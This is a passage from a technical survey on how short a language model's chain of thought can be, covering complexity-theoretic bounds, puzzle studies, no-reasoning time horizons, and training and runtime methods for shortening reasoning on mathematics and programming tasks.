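This needs no further training. On 141 problems that both the strict and the new model solved, the new model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), measured on the five largest tests for each problem. Where the strict model's programs took more than a second, the new model's ran 1.30 times as fast. A language model attributed 48% of the clear speedups to better algorithms or data structures and 33% to input, output or constant factors. The algorithmic share is far higher than in CWM's case, but the comparison left out speedups below 5%, which would include many small savings. Pushing the weights much further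 makes the model run out of tokens before it finishes an answer.

Evidence that the gains transfer to other programming languages is limited. Chambon and colleagues trained and tested only in Python. Jing and colleagues tested their model on EffiBench-X problems in C++, Python, Java, Go and JavaScript, the last of which wasn't in its training data. Its programs ran 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved, and won 57.9% of the comparisons. Combined time and memory use improved by 4.3%, although the reward didn't include memory. Jing and colleagues call the transfer modest and don't claim that it is statistically significant.

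## How short can a chain of thought be and still give the right answer?

Each token in a chain of thought is a step in a computation, so computer scientists can prove how the number of tokens has to grow with the size of the input, much as they do for the running time of programs. Such a proof applies to every model of a certain kind and to inputs of every size. For any single input, the minimum could be zero, because some model might have memorized the answer. A particular model also has its own minimum, which depends on its training and may be much higher than the proven one. Researchers have to estimate it by experiment.

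### Why a model needs tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, and its attention heads combine information from each token with information from earlier ones. A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do when each step needs the result of the one before. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the model takes that token as input to its first layer and continues from there.

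Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on how many operations Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, can do in sequence between one token and the next. They broke each model down into operations on one or two numbers, such as additions and multiplications, and counted the longest sequence in which each operation depends on the one before. For the version with a billion parameters, the limit is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T operations on a text of T tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds eight. The largest version can do at most 11,662 in sequence. A reasoning step takes many of these operations, so far fewer reasoning steps fit between two tokens.

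### What longer chains make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what transformers can compute with different numbers of intermediate tokens. The first row of the table comes from earlier work.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
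| About log n | At most the problems that a program can solve with about log n memory |
| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and some others, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time and may change state after each symbol.

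One problem that needs a long chain is finding out whether a network of one-way roads connects one town to another. The route may have many stages, and each stage starts where the last one ended. If some widely believed conjectures about complexity classes are true, no transformer can solve this for all networks without a chain, or even with a chain of about log n tokens. A chain of about n² tokens is enough.

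A logarithmic chain is very short and might grow only from 10 tokens to 20 as the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. It also adds little power. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), transformers with the usual form of attention stay within TC⁰ even with one.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. They also showed that, for an input of length n, a Turing machine needs only about t² + n² steps to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. So any problem that a short chain can solve also has a fast algorithm. If the fastest algorithm for some problem took n⁴ steps, a chain of n^1.5 tokens couldn't solve it, because a Turing machine could imitate that chain in about n³ steps. The chain would need at least about n² tokens.

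These theorems describe idealized transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. To prove what chains can do, they also assume that each attention head divides its attention equally among only the highest-scoring tokens, and they slightly change how the model normalizes its numbers. Their proofs of what chains can't do don't need these last two assumptions.

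Other theorems relax some of these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with fixed precision, T tokens are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use standard attention and rounded numbers, but their models have to get slightly larger as the text gets longer. All these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

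### Problems that need a token for every item

The theorems above show that some chains must grow faster than log n, but those chains could still be very short. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved much stronger limits without relying on conjectures, but they assumed that each attention head looks at only one token at a time.

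Amiri and colleagues' simplest example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of n bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A model can solve it in n tokens by writing the parity so far after each bit. They proved that the length of any chain that solves parity must grow at least in proportion to n.

Suppose the input has 1,000 bits. The proof shows that some of them, say 100, can be fixed so that the attention heads attend to them instead of most of the others. Fixing a few more bits, say 10, then determines any one token of the chain. Fixing 500 more bits therefore determines a chain of 50 tokens and the answer. The other 400 bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must get some inputs wrong. The model can avoid these errors only if its chain grows in proportion to the length of the input.

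A single head can check whether all the bits are ones without any chain, by looking for a zero, even though the answer depends on every bit. So showing that every bit matters and that each head reads only one doesn't prove that a task needs a chain.

Amiri and colleagues proved similar limits for finding the median of a list, multiplying two numbers and finding a route through a network. For multiplication, they also found a chain of about n log n tokens, much shorter than the roughly n² tokens needed for the method taught in school. For problems that a finite automaton can solve, the transformer either needs no chain or needs one that grows in proportion to the input.

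Small transformers trained on parity still succeeded when the chain of thought included only every second or third running parity, but failed when it skipped more. The chain can therefore be two or three times shorter than one that includes every running parity, but its length still grows linearly with the length of the input.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) assumed a different limit, that only a few bits of summary and a few individual tokens can pass from any earlier part of the text to the rest in one step. They proved that three problems then need chains that grow at least in proportion to the input. The first is deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, and the second is finding a route through a network. The third, which is nearly the same as two-sum, is deciding whether any two numbers in a list add up to a target, in arithmetic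 that wraps around like a clock. For a list of n numbers, a chain of about n tokens is also enough to solve this third problem, since the model can write down the partner each number needs and check whether it is in the list.

Some hard problems need fewer tokens. For example, if each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, following ten of these pointers takes about ten tokens, however long the list is.

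The two sets of limits differ on parity, which needs no chain in Tomlinson and colleagues' model because one bit can summarize the input so far, so neither set applies to every possible transformer. Real models seem to face similar limits, though. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their three problems with inputs of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, it was nearly perfect, and the length of its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input.

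The models also used more tokens than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on some problems with 101 items, or about 80 to 90 per item. GPT-5.2 was tested with its hidden reasoning turned off, so that it wrote its working in the answer instead. On the two-sum and network problems of the same size, it reached near-perfect accuracy with a limit of 200 words, but not with limits of 50 or 100.

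### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The player must move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and 15 take 32,767. If a model uses ten tokens per move, listing the solution for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens. No training method can shorten this list much, because the answer has to include every move.

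A program that prints the same list is very short:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(15, "A", "B", "C")
```

For 20 disks, only the number in the last line changes. A model that can write and run code needs a chain just long enough to find the method, because the computer carries out the steps. Similarly, a model that solves two-sum by searching the list in its chain of thought needs more tokens for a longer list, but the hash-table program is the same for ten numbers or ten million. The lower bounds on chain length therefore don't apply to writing a program, although they become relevant if the model checks its program by tracing through an example by hand.

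The program still makes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so its running time grows exponentially. At 100 million moves per second, it would finish 15 disks in less than a millisecond, but 64 disks would take about 5,800 years.

An easier question, such as which disk moves at step m, can have a short answer without any program. If the disks are numbered from the smallest, the number of the disk that moves is one plus the number of times m can be evenly divided by 2. Since 20,000 can be divided five times, the 20,000th move is of the sixth-smallest disk. A model that knows this rule can work out the answer in a few dozen tokens, while one that doesn't might list all the earlier moves.

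### The Apple puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They gave the models up to 64,000 tokens and asked for complete lists of moves. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although most had plenty left. They concluded that the models had a fundamental limit on how far their reasoning could scale.

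Critics objected that the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for 6,400 moves, which is enough for a Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). They also pointed out that a model may be able to write a program that solves the puzzle even if it can't list every move.

The token limit doesn't explain all the failures. The attempted solutions in Claude's chains of thought were nearly always wrong from eight disks on, even though eight disks take only 255 moves. A small chance of error on each move may be the reason. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting all 255 right. That would also fit the study's finding that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out. The models are now several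 generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

### The shortest chain for a particular model

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the reasoning length at which a model is most often right, which they call the critical length. They used ten tasks that a finite automaton can solve, such as following a series of swaps or directions. This let them separately vary two kinds of difficulty, the number of steps the automaton takes and the number of states it has. For each combination, they grouped a model's answers by length and found the group with the highest accuracy.

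Critical length tended to grow with the number of steps for all 11 models that Lee and colleagues compared, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.96. They report an average of 0.80, although the individual figures average 0.78. The correlation with the number of states averaged only 0.23 but varied widely, from −0.88 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B. The number of steps is therefore the better guide for most models, though the number of states may still matter for some.

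These results fit the theorems, in which extra tokens let a model carry out more steps in sequence. But the critical length is the length at which accuracy is highest, and shorter chains may also give the right answer fairly often.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that an ideal model's reasoning length should be proportional to a question's complexity, which they define as the number of elementary steps in the shortest correct solution. This can't be true of every problem, because checking whether an n-bit string is all ones takes a Turing machine n steps, but a transformer can do it without a chain of thought.

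Finding the shortest solution is usually impractical, so Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of their proposal. The first is that harder questions should get longer chains. They wrote 40 questions, each in 30 versions that required the model to repeat the same operation between 1 and 30 times. Most models produced longer chains when a question required more repetitions, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so reliably only in mathematics and science. In programming, the correlation between its chain length and the number of repetitions was just 0.15.

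The other consequence is that two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. Most models failed this test. In a related example, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 1,197 tokens on a squaring question but only 817 on one that asked for a sum and then its square. It was also right more often on the second question (50% against 38%), so it evidently didn't need all 1,197 tokens for the squaring.

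*TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of the shortest chain of thought a model needs to answer a question correctly, as a target for training it to write shorter chains. The model answers the question many times, and the estimate is the length of the shortest correct chain. If it gives correct answers after 6,000 and 3,500 tokens and a wrong one after 900, the estimate is 3,500. More samples can lower the estimate but never raise it, and the paper defines the "minimal sufficient length" as the value the estimate approaches as the number of samples grows without limit.

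On mathematics problems, the estimated minimum length seemed to level off within a few hundred samples, usually below 4,096 tokens. Smaller models had shorter minimums than larger ones.

Under this definition, the minimum could fall to the length of the shortest lucky guess if samples were unlimited, because a model that answers often enough will sometimes guess correctly after hardly any reasoning. The estimates from a few hundred samples are more useful, but they still measure the shortest chain that worked once. A user needs a length that works nearly every time, which may be much longer.

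### Answers without a chain of thought

Models can answer some questions correctly without a chain of thought, and the number of such questions is growing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff with Redwood Research and others, measured how hard a question can be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics and programming, and required them to answer immediately.

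For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success against the time people take to answer the same questions. The model's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Some of the human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of them.

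Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by how many reasoning tokens an older model, o3-mini, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, meaning that it answered about half the questions of that difficulty correctly without any reasoning tokens. The minimum for a model can therefore fall a long way even though the minimum for the problem stays the same.

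Ward and colleagues' trend pointed to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has already passed 7 minutes and may have reached 25. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly all the test questions correctly. At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years. Astra did much better on tasks that require many steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find the next. This fits its results in PerfArena, where it wrote fast programs with almost no reasoning.

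More layers would allow more steps between tokens, but they probably don't explain most of the long-term trend. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the amount of sequential computation open models can do without writing anything readable depends mostly on their number of layers. That amount has grown slowly in recent years. Models may instead have learned to use their layers better. Closed models such as Astra could differ in ways that outsiders can't check.

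The theorems allow a better model to handle larger inputs before it needs a chain of thought. But as long as its number of layers is fixed, a problem such as finding a route through a network will eventually become too large for it to solve without one.

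## How can chains of thought be made shorter?

Developers can train a model to write shorter chains of thought, or leave the model unchanged and limit its reasoning each time it runs. Most of the training methods use reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Researchers have developed them mainly on mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check.

### A reward for short correct answers

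Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, have a model answer each problem eight times. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer earns

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std)

Here mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that problem. σ gives a value between 0 and 1, as in DPO, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

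Suppose a model gives one wrong answer and three correct ones, of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The correct answers have a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,633. With α = 0.2, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | (length − mean) / std | σ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
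| Wrong | | | 0 |

A correct answer always earns more than 1 − α (0.8 here), so even a very long one earns more than a wrong one. Because the formula compares answers only with others to the same problem, it doesn't penalize answers to hard problems for needing more tokens. Correct answers of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 tokens would earn the same three rewards. However, so would correct answers of 3,990, 4,000 and 4,010 tokens, even though the shortest saves only 20 tokens compared with the longest.

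Arora and Zanette train with RLOO, which scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. In the example, the correct answers score +0.37, +0.30 and +0.23, and the wrong one scores −0.90, so correctness affects the scores much more than length does. Without the wrong answer, the three scores would be +0.08, 0 and −0.08.

GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn these last three scores into +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The result would be the same for any α, so lowering α would no longer weaken the penalty on problems that the model always solves. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy dropped sharply.

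They also prove that, in an idealized setting, the model that maximizes this kind of reward is always right. They assume that the model can assign any probabilities to the possible responses to each problem, and that at least one of those responses is correct. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one then always raises the expected reward.

The first assumption is very strong. A model that could assign any probabilities could also put all its probability on the shortest correct response, which might be the answer with no reasoning. So although the theorem shows that the reward doesn't favor short wrong answers over long correct ones, a real model could still lose accuracy during training.

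In practice, accuracy fell slightly. Arora and Zanette trained two models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning small Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's output. With α = 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α = 0.2, its answers on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell by two points.

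Some of this shortening came from the training itself, since answers also became shorter with α = 0. Compared with the α = 0 model, the α = 0.2 model used 77% fewer tokens on easy school problems but only 22% fewer on AIME. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answers and DPO on pairs of long and short ones both worked worse than cutting off the original model's answers at a token limit.

### When to apply a penalty, and how strongly

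A length penalty that works on a trained reasoning model can do harm if it starts too early. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a length reward from the beginning of training, based on one used for the reasoning model Kimi k1.5. Answers soon became very short, and accuracy was unstable. The reward also penalizes long wrong answers, which discourages a model from exploring before it has learned to solve the problems.

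Their "lazy" penalty applies only when the answer is correct, it is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct answer to the same problem, and the model's accuracy on the current batch is close to its best so far. In their logic experiment, the margins were 200 tokens and five percentage points, so if the model's best accuracy was 80%, the penalty switched off whenever accuracy fell below 75%.

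In that experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles about two to eight people. The model's final accuracy was 93%, compared with 79% after ordinary training, and its answers averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. With Arora and Zanette's reward, accuracy was only 68%. The comparison with their reward is a little unfair, because Arora and Zanette designed it for a model that could already reason well.

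The gain in accuracy didn't carry over to mathematics. In the largest of three mathematics experiments, average length fell from 3,072 to 1,700 tokens, while accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%, mostly because the model solved one more AIME problem. Adding the Kimi reward only after ordinary training gave a similar length (1,678 tokens) and 46.8% accuracy. The main advantage of the lazy penalty here was that training took less compute, because answers were a third shorter on average over the whole run.

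Choosing the strength of a penalty is also difficult, because the right value changes as the model learns. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), adjusts it automatically to hold a target length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and an answer longer than the target loses

λ × (length / target − 1)

After each training step, the penalty weight λ rises if the average answer was longer than the target and falls if it was shorter. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens loses 0.05 of reward. If the average answer in that step has 10,000 tokens, λ rises to 0.1075 at the adjustment rate used for the smallest model. Answers below the target get no bonus, so training does not reward making them even shorter.

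This reward doesn't always score correct answers higher than wrong ones. If λ reached 1, the highest value allowed, a correct answer three times as long as the target would score −1, the same as a wrong one.

On four sets of competition problems, LEASH cut the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers by 62.7%, from 15,727 to 5,873 tokens, and raised accuracy from 33.1% to 33.9%. A fixed penalty cut the average to 6,635 tokens and lowered accuracy to 31.5%. Results were less favorable for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much more accurate model. A target of 12,000 tokens cut length by 26.2% and lowered accuracy by about one point, while a target of 8,000 cut length by 38.4% and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. With the 8,000-token target, adjusting the penalty was hardly better than keeping it fixed.

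Other methods take a problem's difficulty into account. Adaptive length penalties (ALP) are weaker on problems the model seldom solves, where it may need to explore. LASER-D uses a length reward that also depends on difficulty. In tests on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, LASER-D cut average length by 38%, 36% and 34% respectively. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points and 1.0 point for the two smaller models and fell by 1.1 points for the largest.

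*SmartThinker*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), estimates a separate target for every problem. Some earlier methods aim for the shortest correct answer, but that answer may have been a lucky guess. SmartThinker instead assumes that the lengths of all answers, and of the correct ones, each follow a bell curve. If all answers have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and correct answers have m₂ and s₂, then accuracy is highest at

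best length = (s₁² × m₂ − s₂² × m₁) / (s₁² − s₂²)

as long as s₁ is larger than s₂. Suppose all answers average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500. The estimated best length is about 3,700 tokens, below both averages. If correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, the target moves above the averages, and few or no answers lose reward for their length.

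SmartThinker also limits the penalty by making it proportional to the share of wrong answers, so that GRPO never gives a correct answer a negative score. Taken literally, the formula removes the penalty when every answer is right, although models often waste the most tokens on these easy problems. Hu and colleagues report that SmartThinker shortened answers by up to 52.6% while improving accuracy.

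### Which part of the chain to penalize

In all these methods, a long answer gets a single score, so training discourages its useful steps as much as its redundant ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SWAP, a method that divides the length penalty among the steps. SWAP splits a chain into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The steps that raise it least get the largest share of the penalty.

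The target length is the median length of the correct answers to the same problem. If the target is 4,000 tokens and a correct answer has 6,000, the total penalty is 0.5. Suppose the chain has only three steps, and the first raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 while the others leave it unchanged. With the method's temperature set to 1, the first step gets a penalty of 0.03 and the others get 0.23 each.

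To check this measure of usefulness, Li and colleagues deleted late steps from chains that had led to correct answers, then had the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring one.

On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, SWAP shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers by 56.3% and raised accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. Spreading the length penalty evenly over the steps gave nearly the same accuracy (46.3%) but used 26% more tokens. A version trained with no length penalty reached 45.7%, so most of the accuracy gain came from the rest of the training.

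Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but answers to programming problems also became shorter. On LiveCodeBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell by 41%, while its pass@1 rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell by 45%, and its pass@1 fell from 31.5% to 30.9%. Before training, the larger model's answers averaged 31,055 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. Much of that reduction may therefore come from answers that would otherwise have been cut off at the limit.

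*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to individual tokens. Its method, AES, identifies tokens with high entropy, where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" often appear at these points, and the model may start checking its work again. AES penalizes the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy, but only in correct answers, and only past the length of the shortest correct answer to the same problem.

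AES shortened the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers on four mathematics benchmarks by 46.7%, while average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. On MATH-500 alone, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.7%. Penalizing an equal number of random tokens made the MATH-500 answers even shorter (1,734 tokens instead of 2,103) but lowered accuracy to 88.5%, so the choice of tokens matters.

A much simpler method is to cut answers off at a token limit during training. An answer that hasn't finished within the limit gets no reward, so the model learns to finish sooner. ThinkPrune does this with a limit that falls from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. In the LEASH tests, it shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 65.9%, slightly more than LEASH did, but accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

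### How much the refinements help

The table below shows changes relative to the model before training, except for the lazy penalty, which is compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests use different problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, MATH-500 | DeepSeek 7B | −30% | −1 |
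| Lazy penalty, logic | Qwen2.5-7B | −80% | +14 |
| LASER-D | DeepSeek 1.5B | −38% | +1.7 |
| LASER-D | Qwen3-14B | −34% | −1.1 |
| LEASH, target 4,000 | DeepSeek 1.5B | −63% | +0.8 |
| LEASH, target 8,000 | Qwen3-4B | −38% | −5.5 |
| ThinkPrune | DeepSeek 1.5B | −66% | −1.7 |
| SWAP | DeepSeek 1.5B | −56% | +4.2 |
| SWAP | Qwen3-14B | −48% | +1.7 |
| AES | DeepSeek 1.5B | −53% | +3.8 |
| AES | DeepSeek 7B | −47% | +1.1 |

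Most of the largest cuts in length without a loss of accuracy are for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from January 2025. It writes very long answers for a model of its ability, and shorter ones may help it partly because fewer reach the token limit.

Comparing SWAP with the untrained model also credits the length penalty with everything else the model learned in training. For Qwen3-14B, GRPO with no length penalty raised accuracy by 1.5 points and shortened answers by 16%. SWAP used 38% fewer tokens than that version, but was only 0.2 points more accurate. This is still a good result, but the penalty probably didn't make the model much better at reasoning. The result fits the finding by Nohara and colleagues that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length.

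### Models that run out of tokens before answering

Users who can't retrain a model have to control its reasoning as it runs. Otherwise, on a programming task, the model may run out of tokens before it writes the program. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters up to 32,000 tokens per task for both the reasoning and the program. They counted how often a model used all its tokens while still reasoning, which they call overflow.

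Overflow was rare on short functions for most models, but OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of these tasks. On harder problems, several models overflowed more than half the time. Some models also overflowed often on a task where they only had to name an input that makes a function return a given output, so long programs weren't the only cause. Among the three Qwen3 models, the larger ones overflowed less.

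In 94% of the overflowing answers, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same text at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. Long reasoning alone wasn't a sign of looping, since 99% of the chains that exceeded 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer contained no loop.

The overflow rates may be higher than most users would see. Twist and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, which makes loops more likely. DeepSeek recommends some randomness for its models. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, which used such randomness, a rule that cut chains once they became repetitive removed only 2% to 6% of the reasoning on programming tasks.

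### Turning reasoning off or asking for less of it

The simplest way to shorten a chain of thought is to turn reasoning off, which some models allow. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* compares Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, running each task five times in each mode.

| Benchmark | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (short functions) | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 tokens |
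| MBPP Pro (short functions) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy (bugs in real projects) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 tokens |

The gain on MBPP Pro wasn't statistically significant. If the medians are close to the averages, reasoning used about 60,000 tokens for each additional task solved on HumanEval Pro and 160,000 on MBPP Pro.

Reasoning helps much more on hard problems. Twist and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-32B's pass@1 by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and by 30 on CodeContests, another set of contest problems. But some models that often ran out of tokens while reasoning did as well or better without it, because they then at least produced a program.

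Effort settings offer levels between no reasoning and unlimited reasoning, with the mixed results that Sun and colleagues found.

Anyone can ask for shorter reasoning in the prompt, but this doesn't work reliably. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested several such prompts on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

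| Instruction | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | |
| Skip the reasoning | 68.8% | 45.3% |
| Stay within an overall word limit | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| Stay within a word limit for each step | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Plan, with a budget for each part | 59.6% | 53.9% |

Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems. With an overall word limit, it dropped from 94.4% to 89.2% on MATH-500, but from 83.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2025. The model did better when told to skip reasoning than when told to keep it short, perhaps because it worked through the problem in its answer instead.

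Twist and colleagues found that similar prompts had very different effects on different models in programming tasks. Telling Qwen3-8B to consider a few main points, such as inputs and edge cases, instead of reasoning step by step reduced overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy. The same prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, as did a plain request to be concise, although this model had rarely overflowed before. All the prompts made OpenReason-7B overflow more often.

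Setting a numerical limit in the prompt didn't give much control either. With a limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens, only OLMo3-7B exceeded that length much less often than before (22% of the time instead of 36%).

### Enforcing a limit

A hard budget limits the number of tokens a model can use for its chain of thought. When the model reaches the limit, the software running it inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, and the model has to start its answer. Twist and colleagues tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens out of a total of 32,000, with the rest available for the program.

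Most of the models benefited. With the best limit for each model, CodeReason-7B's average accuracy rose by almost 20 points, three other models that had often overflowed improved less, and the larger Qwen3 models did about as well as before. On harder problems, several models kept improving as the limit rose, but on short questions about what a function does, the Qwen3 models got most of the benefit from the first few thousand tokens.

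Twist and colleagues also calculated the number of tokens per correct answer. For Llama-R1-8B, it fell from about 300,000 with unlimited reasoning to 61,000 with the best limit. These figures are averages of six ratios, so they mostly reflect the hardest benchmarks, where the model solved few problems. Dividing the model's overall average of about 15,000 tokens by its accuracy of 29% gives only about 52,000 tokens per correct answer with unlimited reasoning. The limits also look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the best one for each model after seeing the results.

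Setting the limit too low can greatly reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues cut off the thinking of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at 4,000 tokens on three sets of mathematics problems. The average length fell from 9,980 to 3,625 tokens, and accuracy from 60.7% to 41.9%. A model trained to be brief makes better use of a small number of tokens. With about 1,000 tokens on easy school problems, Jiang and colleagues' AES model solved 85.2%, while the original model solved 80.1%.

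### How much of a chain does a program need?

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* tests whether half a chain is enough to write a correct program. The researchers stored complete chains from four reasoning models for 866 Python tasks. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned off, then wrote new programs from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each chain. For comparison, it also wrote programs from the full chains.

| Source of the chains | HumanEval Pro: full chain | Half | Quarter | MBPP Pro: full chain | Half | Quarter |
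|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 76.2% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 78.7% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 69.4% | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 77.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 64.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The researchers conclude that about half of a stored chain can be removed without a significant change in accuracy.

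The results are also compatible with a real loss of accuracy. Accuracy was lower with half a chain in seven of the eight comparisons, and the average drop across all eight was 1.4 points. HumanEval Pro has only 164 tasks, so a three-point drop is about five tasks, which is too few to detect reliably.

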